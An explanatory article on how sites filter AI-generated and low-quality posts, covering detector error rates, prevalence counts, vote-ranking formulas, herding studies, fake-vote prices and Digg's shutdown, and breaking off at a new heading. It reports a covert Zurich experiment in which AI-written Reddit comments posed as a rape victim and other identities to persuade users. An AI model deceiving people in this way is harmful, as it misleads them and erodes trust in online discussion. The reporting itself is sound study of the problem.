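# Filtering low-quality AI-generated content online: ratings, flags, classifiers and how they are gamed

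## What counts as spam, low-quality writing and AI-generated text

Websites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Facebook publish what their users write, usually without an editor reading it first. They receive far more than anyone could read, and much of it is worthless, so they depend on filters. Users vote posts up or down and flag those they want removed, moderators delete posts, and classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) score posts automatically. Most of these methods were developed when a page of fluent prose took time to write. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to generate such a page in seconds for almost nothing, so fluency and length, which used to be weak evidence of a writer's effort, now indicate very little.

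Spam is unwanted content, such as junk email, that someone sends or posts in bulk for their own gain. It counts as spam whether a person, a script or a language model wrote it.

AI slop is low-effort content that people make with generative AI, usually in bulk, and that offers its reader little or nothing. In the 2010s, "slop" was forum slang for lazy, interchangeable films and the like, and people began applying it to AI output once text-to-image models appeared, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026). No one has defined the term precisely. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think no one can, and instead list features that most slop shares: surface competence without substance, far less effort than the result would otherwise have taken, and suitability for mass production. Someone reading a single post can see that it lacks substance, but has to guess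 how much effort went into it and at what scale it was produced.

AI-generated text is text that a model wrote outright. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model edited or partly rewrote. Detection companies and researchers define these categories differently. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, sorts posts into Human, AI Detected, AI Polished and Mixed, according to its announcement *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms*. Its competitor Pangram also counts a text as AI-assisted if a model drafted it and some human elements remain, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) groups together all text "generated with or revised by" a language model. A figure for "AI text" may therefore include an essay whose author only used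 a model to rework the sentences.

### Origin and quality

Who or what wrote a text is one question, and whether it is worth reading is another. Every combination of answers occurs:

| | Useful | Worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | A historian's answer to a question on a forum | An article padded out to rank in search results |
| **A model wrote it** | An accurate summary of a long discussion | AI slop |

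AI-assisted writing falls between human-written and AI-generated text. Slop is only the low-quality part of AI-generated text, yet people routinely treat all AI-generated text as slop. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) is based on a count of posts that a detector marked as AI writing, but its summary describes LinkedIn as having "twice as much AI slop" as social media overall. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who appears in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), browses LinkedIn with a detector switched on and does not open the posts it marks. That may be sensible if most of them are slop, but Noll is using a measurement of origin to judge quality, and because he never reads the marked posts, he cannot find out how many are not slop.

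Quality is harder to measure than origin, which is at least a matter of fact, even when nobody can establish it. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had three professional copy-editors judge whether the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries were slop. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, but a measure that corrects for this still reached only 0.21 at best. The editors agreed much more about which passages were bad than about whether those passages made the whole text slop. Between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlighting.

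### Four hard cases

AI-assisted writing is not necessarily spam or slop. For example, an engineer might draft a post in English, her second language, and have a model polish it. If she knows her subject, the post is useful, but a filter that looks for AI-generated text may still flag it, and so may other users. Gilbert (2026), who moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, reports in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that users increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI. She says that the accused are often real people with expertise, and that the accusations often fall on people who are learning English or have disabilities. The forum's own rules allow some use of AI. A LinkedIn representative similarly told users that many people refine their thoughts with AI and that this isn't always bad, according to Fortune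 (2026).

Suppose someone posts a model-written summary of a 400-comment discussion and clearly labels it as AI-generated. If the summary is accurate, it helps readers, so it isn't slop even though a model wrote all of it. A forum might still ban such summaries because a flat ban is easier to apply than a judgement on each one, but the moderators would then be accepting the loss of some useful posts.

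A perfect detector of AI text would never flag the padded search-engine article, because a human wrote it. The article counts as spam if a website publishes thousands of such pages for advertising money, but a single one is just bad writing. It can't be AI slop by definition, although readers may well call it that. Shaib and colleagues note that human writing can read as slop, and they show a human-written news article on which an annotator marked the telltale passages.

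The last case is one good answer, written by a model, that somebody posts a thousand times. Together the copies are plainly spam, but a classifier that reads one text at a time would give each of them the same high score. To catch them, a site has to compare posts or look at what the account is doing. LinkedIn has told reporters that it looks for "exact or near-exact duplicate content", according to InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?*. The case also suggests that quality doesn't depend on the text alone, because a reader who was helped by the first copy wastes time on the tenth.

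### How ordinary users define slop

Li and Banks collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop" or a variant of it, from six forums, dated between January 2023 and early October 2025, and sorted what people said in them into themes. Defects in the content came up most often, 305 times. These included distorted faces and merged bodies, cruelty to animals and children, nonsensical plots and false claims. Complaints that platforms keep pushing the material at people came up 110 times, and accounts of resistance, from assigning blame to cancelling subscriptions, came up 103 times. In another 80 instances people described entertainment or nostalgia, and some of them enjoyed the material. Li and Banks define AI slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". "Constitutional defects" are flaws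 in the content itself, and "platform logics" are the payments and recommendation systems that make it profitable to produce and hard to avoid.

Only 35 of the mentions of defects were objections to something simply because a machine had made it. One of these users liked the message of an AI-generated picture but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Such a person would presumably still call a labelled and accurate AI summary slop. These people seem to be a minority, but we can't tell from this sample how small a minority, because everyone in it had used the words "AI slop" and so had already decided that the content was AI-generated before complaining. The forums also deal mainly with images and video, and Li and Banks's definition is for visual slop. Text can also be incoherent or false, but it has no close equivalent to a melted face, so the defects of AI text are easier to miss.

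### Error rates and base rates

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. For a detector of AI writing, the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it misses. The same terms apply to a filter that judges quality, with acceptable texts in place of human-written ones and unacceptable texts in place of AI-generated ones.

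To work out how many of the posts in the queue were flagged correctly, a moderator needs to know the filter's false positive rate, its false negative rate and the base rate. The base rate is the share of all posts that are of the kind the filter looks for. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, and 10,000 posts pass through it.

| Base rate of AI posts | AI posts caught | Human posts caught | Share of catches that are mistakes |
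|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 3,780 | 58 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 69% |

The detector is the same in each row. On the first site its flags are nearly always correct, but on the last site most of the people it flags wrote their own posts.

### How much there is

The two largest counts of what people see on social media come from companies that sell detectors. Both are based on what users of the companies' own browser extensions scrolled past.

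*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), which Pangram published in July 2026, covers 1,002,627 posts of more than 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The detector marked 13.8% of them as AI-generated. Among posts of over 250 words, it marked about 26% across all five sites and about 41% on LinkedIn. LinkedIn supplied a third of all the posts and 62% of the marked ones, which implies a combined rate of roughly 8% on the other four sites. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how much time these users spend on LinkedIn. Reddit's rate was 4.4% overall but 11.6% for posts that open a discussion. Nearly three quarters of the Reddit items were replies, almost all of them written by humans.

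GPTZero's figures, published in December in *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), draw on 43 million posts from nine sites between February and October 2026. The headline rate of 18% covers only five sites from July to October: LinkedIn (42%), Facebook (25%), X (13%), and Reddit and YouTube (about 5% each).

The two LinkedIn figures are close, but they don't confirm each other because Pangram's 41% is for long posts and GPTZero's 42% is for LinkedIn posts in general. Pangram found 30% among short LinkedIn posts, according to Fortune, so its rate for all LinkedIn posts is below GPTZero's. A third detection firm, Originality.ai, found 53.7% for long posts in January, but from only 99 influential profiles, as PPC Land notes. All three firms found a great deal of AI writing on LinkedIn, but it is doubtful that their figures support a much more precise conclusion.

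Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that his data give a lower bound, because people who install a detector probably dislike AI writing and mute those who post it. That is plausible, but the sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, since people whose feeds are full of slop have more reason to install a detector. GPTZero's sample has the same weakness, because its extension scans only for people who are logged in to a GPTZero account.

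GPTZero's trend is also hard to interpret because its two figures cover different platforms. Hutchinson reports a rise from about 10% early in the year to 19% in July, but the early figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July figure also includes YouTube and Facebook. Adding Facebook, which had a high rate, would have raised the average even if nobody had changed their habits. On LinkedIn alone, the share rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle, so some of the overall rise is probably real.

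The Pew Research Center, which does not sell a detector, ran 490,000 English-language webpages through a free model released by Pangram (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those are not a random selection.

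Unlike the two companies' counts, the Pew study includes a check on real pages from before AI text was common. The model marked about 1% of archived pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, and Pew Research Center attributes most of that to false positives. This 1% can be used to roughly correct the 10% figure. If the model wrongly marks 1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true share is about 9%. If it also misses one AI page in ten, the true share is about 10%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* makes a more careful correction, using several detectors and adjusting separately for each language, text length and type of site. It finds that about four fifths of the growth came from pages on poorly connected domains. Counts of webpages therefore include many that few people may ever visit. For a site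 deciding how to treat its users' posts, the browsing data are more relevant, despite their skewed samples.

All of these figures are estimates of how much writing is AI-generated. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for how much of that writing, or of the human writing around it, is worthless.

### Where a site can act

A site can block a post before publication, show it to fewer people by ranking it lower, or remove it later. The available evidence and the harm from a false positive differ at each stage.

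Before a post is published, no reader has seen it, so the site can judge it only by its text, the account's history and how it was submitted. Sites can often detect bulk posting by software from its speed and repetition. Fortune reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day at this stage. When the filter blocks a post by mistake, the person can't publish it, and other users never learn that it's missing.

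Ranking decides how many people see a post that is already up. Downranking means pushing a post down without deleting it, and Spero notes that LinkedIn has announced it will do this to AI-generated posts. By this stage readers have voted and clicked, so a site can use their reactions instead of guessing who wrote the text. Facebook tends toward this approach. Li and Banks report that one of its vice presidents has said it treats slop like any other content and leaves the recommendation system to follow what people respond to. An author whose post is wrongly downranked loses some readers and may never notice.

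Removal is the bluntest of the three and most often involves human judgement. It usually happens after some people have read the post. The moderators of AskHistorians delete every answer that lacks depth, whoever wrote it, to leave room for better answers that take longer to write. They also remove AI-generated answers and ban bots, so they have to decide who is human. Gilbert admits that they have sometimes banned real people by mistake. The forum lets people appeal, but she has seen some people withdraw from the community after being wrongly accused.

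## Votes and ratings as a measure of quality

If readers' votes reflect the quality of posts, a site can rank posts by votes without knowing who or what wrote each one, and AI slop will rank low for the same reason that bad human writing does. Whether this works depends partly on how the site turns votes into a ranking, but mostly on how people vote.

### Turning votes into a ranking

The simplest method subtracts downvotes from upvotes. A news site can't use this net score alone, because last year's most popular story would stay at the top. Hacker News, where programmers share and discuss links, therefore lowers a story's score as it ages. It released its early ranking code together with Arc, the programming language the code is written in, as *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, compared the formula with the site's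 top 60 stories over several days and found that it mostly held:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Because the exponent on age is larger than the one on votes, every story eventually falls in the ranking. A ten-hour-old story with 101 votes scores 0.45, while a one-hour-old story with 11 votes scores 0.87 and ranks above it. The older story would need about 227 votes to match that score.

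The penalties are separate from the vote count. Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories in November 2013 had one. A penalty factor of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as 0.3 of a vote. A story with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes got an especially heavy penalty, which was meant to stop flame wars. So even then, the site's operators helped determine what appeared on the front page, along with its voters. The site's moderator dang wrote in 2026 that "the regular voting system is never enough".

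Product reviews and answers to technical questions stay useful for years, so sites usually want the best-liked ones at the top regardless of age. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, explains why the two obvious methods fail. Ranking by positive votes minus negative votes favours the items with the most votes, even if nearly half of those votes are negative. Ranking by the share of positive votes puts an item with two votes, both positive, above one with 100 positive votes out of 101.

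Miller's solution is to rank items by the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. Roughly, it is the lowest level of approval among readers in general that would still be compatible with the votes so far. If p is the share of positive votes, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), then:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

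For 9 positive votes out of 10, this is (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) ÷ 1.384, or about 0.60. For 90 out of 100, it is (0.900 + 0.019 − 0.062) ÷ 1.038, or about 0.83. Both items have 90% approval, but the second scores higher because it has ten times as many votes.

| Positive votes | Net score | Share positive | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 9 of 10 | 8 | 90% | 0.60 |
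| 90 of 100 | 80 | 90% | 0.83 |
| 100 of 101 | 99 | 99% | 0.95 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 200 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 5,500 of 10,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 0.54 |

The formula treats votes as a random sample of readers' opinions, so it corrects for chance error in small samples. It doesn't correct for voters copying each other or all missing the same mistake. A post with 90 upvotes out of 100 votes scores 0.83 even if the upvotes came about in one of these ways.

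### Clicks, reading time and other implicit signals

Votes are explicit signals, because the reader means to express an opinion. Sites also collect implicit signals, such as whether someone clicked on a post, how long they spent on it and whether they scrolled past. These are far more plentiful than votes. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged everything 309 registered Reddit users did on the site for a year. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions.

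Miller points out that people who find something mediocre often don't bother to rate it, so a view without a vote is also informative. He suggests dividing positive ratings by page views. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* suggests also estimating, from scrolling and screen size, whether each user read the item.

But implicit signals, such as clicks and reading time, are harder to interpret. People click before reading the post, so clicks mainly measure the appeal of the headline. Clicks also depend on where the site places the post. In a study by Glenski and colleagues, users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. Reading time is ambiguous too, because a padded article takes longer to read than a concise one.

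### Whether voters read the post

Trusting votes means assuming that voters read the post, judge it independently of each other, are able to judge it, and vote on its merit. If all four assumptions held, a high score would be good evidence of quality, and the author's identity would hardly matter.

Reddit users often vote on posts they haven't read. In a study by Glenski and colleagues, users voted on 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they had opened neither the content nor the comments first. Nearly a third of these voters looked inside a post before voting less than 20% of the time, and only 17% did so at least 80% of the time.

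The users were volunteers, and a few very active ones may have skewed the totals. Some may have read a linked article elsewhere, and the headline can be enough to judge a joke or a news item. The 73% applies only to posts, which Reddit lists by title. The same users cast more than four times as many votes on comments, where the text normally appears beside the voting buttons. The finding is therefore less worrying for a forum that ranks answers than for a site that ranks links to articles, where a model-written article with a good headline can collect votes from people who never read it.

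### Whether voters judge independently

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether people vote independently of earlier votes on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. They assigned the votes at random because a comment with early upvotes may simply be a good comment. The next person to see a comment given an upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average.

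The fake downvotes had no lasting effect. Some readers followed them, but others offset this by upvoting the comment to correct what they thought was an unfair score. According to MIT News, herding appeared under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the upvote changed how the same kinds of people voted, rather than only attracting more generous voters.

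Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with different results. One random upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. One random downvote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. The downvotes may have done lasting damage because Reddit orders comments by score, so fewer people see a downvoted comment, whereas the earlier study's site ordered them by time. The direction of the bias seems to depend on a site's design, but in both experiments a single random vote changed the final scores.

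In the Hacker News formula, 25% more votes would make up for a little over an hour of ageing in a ten-hour-old story. That's enough to reorder neighbouring stories, but not to carry a worthless one to the top. A boost of that size still makes an early fake vote more valuable to whoever casts it.

Sites can weaken the herding by hiding scores. *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (2017) notes that Reddit often hides them on new posts, and about 40% of the interactions in its data involved a post with no visible score. Readers can still see which post is at the top, though. A random order would give the least biased ratings, according to an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that Glenski and Weninger describe, but it would also show people a lot of material that doesn't interest them.

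### Whether voters can judge

In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it. The moderators' reason was that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", as Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports. In a longer extract that Willison (2022) quotes, they explain why voting hadn't solved the problem. The answers looked good and took almost no effort to produce, so people posted thousands of them without checking. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer closely to see that it was wrong, and the site's volunteers couldn't keep up. Stack Overflow later extended the ban to all generative AI, even when it was only used to reword an answer that a person had written.

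In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers answers from ChatGPT alongside human answers from Stack Overflow. The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's the other 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong, so about 27% of all their choices went to a wrong answer from ChatGPT. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, yet participants overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to its thorough and articulate style.

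The 77% depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers on offer were wrong, so it doesn't mean that people are drawn to errors. The 39% is more useful here, although it comes from only 12 people.

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) offers contrary evidence. Its authors compared answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions themselves and preferred ChatGPT's for 97. They found no fundamentally wrong answers from either source. But they chose mainly by readability, comprehensiveness and informativeness, qualities similar to those that misled Kabir and colleagues' participants.

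A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If each voter independently has a 39% chance of missing an error, and everyone who notices it votes the answer down, a majority of 11 voters would miss it about 22% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 1% of the time. In practice, voters' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they all see the same confident prose. If 39% is an average over some errors that nearly everyone catches and others that nearly everyone misses, adding voters won't help catch the errors that most people miss.

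How well voters judge posts depends on their attention as well as their expertise. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, reports that some plainly model-written posts there have reached about 20 karma (points from votes). The moderator thinks users can cope with such posts when they concentrate, but that they often skim. The moderator also describes a user who thought a model-written comment was decent but changed their mind after others objected.

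Stack Overflow's ban and both studies of its answers date from 2022 and 2023. Today's models answer routine programming questions much more reliably, which weakens the ban's original justification. But readers haven't necessarily become better at finding the remaining errors, and the models have become more convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

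These experiments used live conversations and measured persuasion rather than accuracy. Still, someone voting on a long, detailed answer has a similar problem, because the answer may contain more claims than anyone will check.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling anyone there. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers describe the experiment in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

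They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the first, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only the post. In the second, personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's posting history. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply. For every post, the system generated 16 drafts and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

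The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that nobody had since deleted. Replies based on the post alone won deltas 17% of the time, and personalised replies 18%. Replies from the model trained on what the forum had rewarded won them only 9% of the time. The rate for human replies was about 3%. The difference between 17% and 18% is well within the margin of error, so the profiling had no clear benefit.

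The experiment tests voters' judgement better than the voting studies in one way, because the person awarding the delta has a reason to read the reply. But it measures whether a reply persuaded one person, not whether it was true. The comparison with humans also somewhat favours the AI, because the 3% for humans covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers did check that speed alone couldn't explain the gap.

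There is less evidence from ordinary votes. The accounts earned more than 10,000 karma in total. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which works out to roughly six points each. There is no human figure for comparison, but voters at least didn't downvote the comments heavily. According to the draft, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written them.

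Many of the comments also relied on lies. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. This makes it harder to separate a comment's quality from its origin. An argument about teachers' pay is as good or bad whoever makes it, but part of the value of a survivor's account is that it happened. A survivor's account made up by a model is worthless as testimony, and a voter can't identify it by reading carefully.

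The delta rates don't measure how easily AI changes people's minds in general, because people come to this forum asking to hear the other side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

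The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it had ended, and told the forum's users in April 2025. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they objected above all that nobody had consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission. The experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had also replaced the arguments the ethics committee had approved with personalised ones without seeking new approval. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Others worried about lasting damage to a forum that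 depends on users believing they are talking to other people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that disclosure would have made it unworkable, that the question was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked every comment for harm. In their prompt for profiling users, however, they told the model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

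The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. The university said that it had no power to and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish. The results remain in a short draft that no journal has reviewed.

### Whether people vote on merit

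Even careful and competent readers may vote for reasons other than quality. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that people on the site he studied with Muchnik and Taylor voted according to how much they enjoyed a comment. Enjoyment is a poor standard for judging medical advice, though a reasonable one for jokes. Hacker News users complain that people downvote opinions just because they disagree with them. People also vote for their friends, and some votes come from fake accounts.

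AI writing has added another reason why votes are an imperfect measure of quality. According to dang, once Hacker News readers think a text sounds like a model's, they place it in a "low-status bucket". If they vote it down because they suspect AI wrote it, they are acting as untrained and rather unreliable detectors. The AI accounts on r/changemyview escaped suspicion completely, and people who naturally write like a chatbot may be wrongly suspected.

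The habit isn't pure prejudice, however. A user who reviews AI-written documents at work told dang that it's impossible to give useful feedback on them, because when the reasoning has a gap, the reader can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to proofread the model's output. Being able to question the author is part of what makes a post on a discussion site worth reading.

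### The case for votes

None of the four premises holds fully, but votes have advantages that are hard to replace. They cost the site little, because readers vote without pay and nobody has to train a classifier. The burden falls on readers instead, since somebody has to see a bad post before anybody can vote it down.

Votes also reflect what a community wants. Professional editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, so a site that writes one definition for everyone will probably get it wrong. With votes, a forum for jokes and a forum for tax advice can apply different standards without writing them down. But a community may want things that aren't good for it, such as confident answers to questions that have no answer.

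The strongest argument for votes is that they give good work involving AI a chance. Stack Overflow's ban covers even an accurate answer that readers found helpful and a model only reworded. If the comparison of 130 questions was right, a ban would also have excluded 97 answers better than the ones the site had. But votes help such work only if enough people who know the subject read it, and when thousands of plausible answers arrive within days, most won't get that many readers.

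## Fake accounts and coordinated voting

A post's score can be misleading even if the post has many careful readers, because the site can't easily tell whether the votes came from separate people. One person can run many accounts to count as many voters. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The term dates from 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* described the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers share files and work without a central operator. Such a network might keep five copies of a file on five machines in case one fails or cheats. If all five are the same computer, the extra copies protect nothing. Votes have the same weakness, since thirty upvotes are evidence of quality only if thirty people cast them.

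Douceur proved that technical tests alone can't realistically stop one person from posing as many. If each newcomer has to solve a computational puzzle, someone whose computer is a hundred times as powerful as the weakest one the system must admit can pass as a hundred newcomers. If the system tests newcomers at different times, one computer can pass as any number of them. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough fake members to vouch for one newcomer can add as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority that checks identities can rule the attack out. A website could be that authority, since it decides who gets an account, but most sites leave the job to email providers and phone companies. Douceur warned that a change in such outside systems can remove the protection without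 anyone noticing.

Brigading is coordinated voting or flagging for a purpose other than judging the post. Participants may all be real people, such as a politician's supporters who follow a link from a group chat to vote down a hostile article. In 2010 the link-sharing site Digg removed its "bury" button, which voted stories down, to stop what it called "bury brigades", according to Know Your Meme's *Digg v4*. Vote exchange is smaller and friendlier, as when a few bloggers upvote each other's posts, often without reading them. An identity check can stop a Sybil attack but not brigading or vote exchange, because each participant in these is one person with one vote.

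Paid voting by real people falls somewhere between a Sybil attack and a brigade. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a website where freelancers take such jobs. One advertisement offered $0.12 for pasting a supplied comment under three YouTube videos, and 440 workers took it. The workers were real people with their own accounts, but they all posted what the buyer told them to.

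### What a place on the front page costs

Fake votes and accounts are cheap. On 2 November 2026, sellers advertised Reddit upvotes at 2 cents, new accounts at 9.3 cents and accounts registered in 2022 at 55.5 cents, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Novaknown is a little-known blog, and these are advertised prices, so buyers may get less than they pay for.

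Suppose a post on a medium-sized forum needs 30 votes in its first hour to reach the front page. At $0.093 each, 30 new accounts cost $2.79, and the attacker can use them again the next day. If the forum gives less weight to votes from new accounts, the attacker can buy more new accounts or switch to old ones.

| Weight of a new account's vote | Cost with new accounts | Cost with accounts from 2022 | Cheaper option |
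|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.79 | $16.65 | $2.79 |
| 1/2 | $5.58 | $16.65 | $5.58 |
| 1/10 | $27.90 | $16.65 | $16.65 |
| 1/100 | $279.00 | $16.65 | $16.65 |

Discounting votes from new accounts can make the attack up to about six times as expensive. Once a new account's vote counts for less than about a sixth of a normal one (0.093 ÷ 0.555 ≈ 0.17), attackers get more voting weight for their money by buying old accounts, and a harsher discount only reduces the weight of real newcomers' votes.

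Renting accounts is even cheaper than buying them. Thirty upvotes at 2 cents each cost 60 cents, and the seller promises that they come from accounts at least six months old with some karma. The price can be this low because the seller uses the same accounts for many customers. If such an account costs somewhere between 9 and 56 cents, it has to cast between 5 and 28 votes before the seller breaks even. A forum that caught every fake account after its first vote would therefore push the price of a vote up to the price of an account. On these figures, catching fake accounts quickly does more than giving less weight to votes from new ones.

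Thirty votes is a realistic number. Glenski and Weninger estimate that very few of a site's daily visitors vote, and early fake votes tend to attract real ones. *A black market for upvotes and likes* found that posts on one marketing forum typically had around ten upvotes. Novaknown estimates that about 20 bought votes, costing 40 cents, would lift a planted Reddit post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. If that's right, a company can profit from fake votes even if few people read the post itself.

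### Digg and LinkedIn

Digg, a site launched in 2004 where people submitted links and voted on them, once had around 40 million monthly visitors. In 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. They knew bots would be a problem. The company promised to keep them out by combining several "signals of trust", and said it might ask people to prove they owned a product before joining a community about it, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

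Digg's open beta began on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Search-engine spammers arrived within hours, having noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. According to Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside vendors' tools, but "none of it was enough". On 13 March its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced that Digg was laying off most of its staff, and the site closed. He wrote that if a platform's votes, comments and engagement can't be trusted, it has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

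Mezzell gave a second reason, unrelated to bots. Digg had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities elsewhere, and it couldn't persuade them to move and bring their friends. *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026) likewise reports that the company failed to find a market against established platforms.

Digg published neither the share of fake votes nor the number of real users, so it's hard to say how much each reason contributed. A company that has failed to attract users also has a motive to blame bots. One Digg user objects on the blog Set Side B that many of the internet's posters may be bots, but most people online only read.

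The two problems probably made each other worse. Fifty fake votes barely affect a story with 2,000 real ones, but they decide how a story with 20 ranks. A new site has few real voters, so it is most vulnerable to fake ones when it needs to impress newcomers. Digg's failure is therefore stronger evidence about new sites than about voting in general. Digg has since returned as an AI news aggregator, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

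Established sites attract automation on a much larger scale. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said in July 2026 that the site had prevented billions of automation attempts in a couple of months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Even two billion in two months would be about 33 million a day. The article's headline describes all of these as comment attempts, but LinkedIn's daily blocks of automated comments add up to only tens of millions in that time, so most of the attempts were other kinds of automation, such as posting at scale. LinkedIn hasn't said how many attempts got through, so the total is little evidence of how good its defences are.

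### Account age and karma

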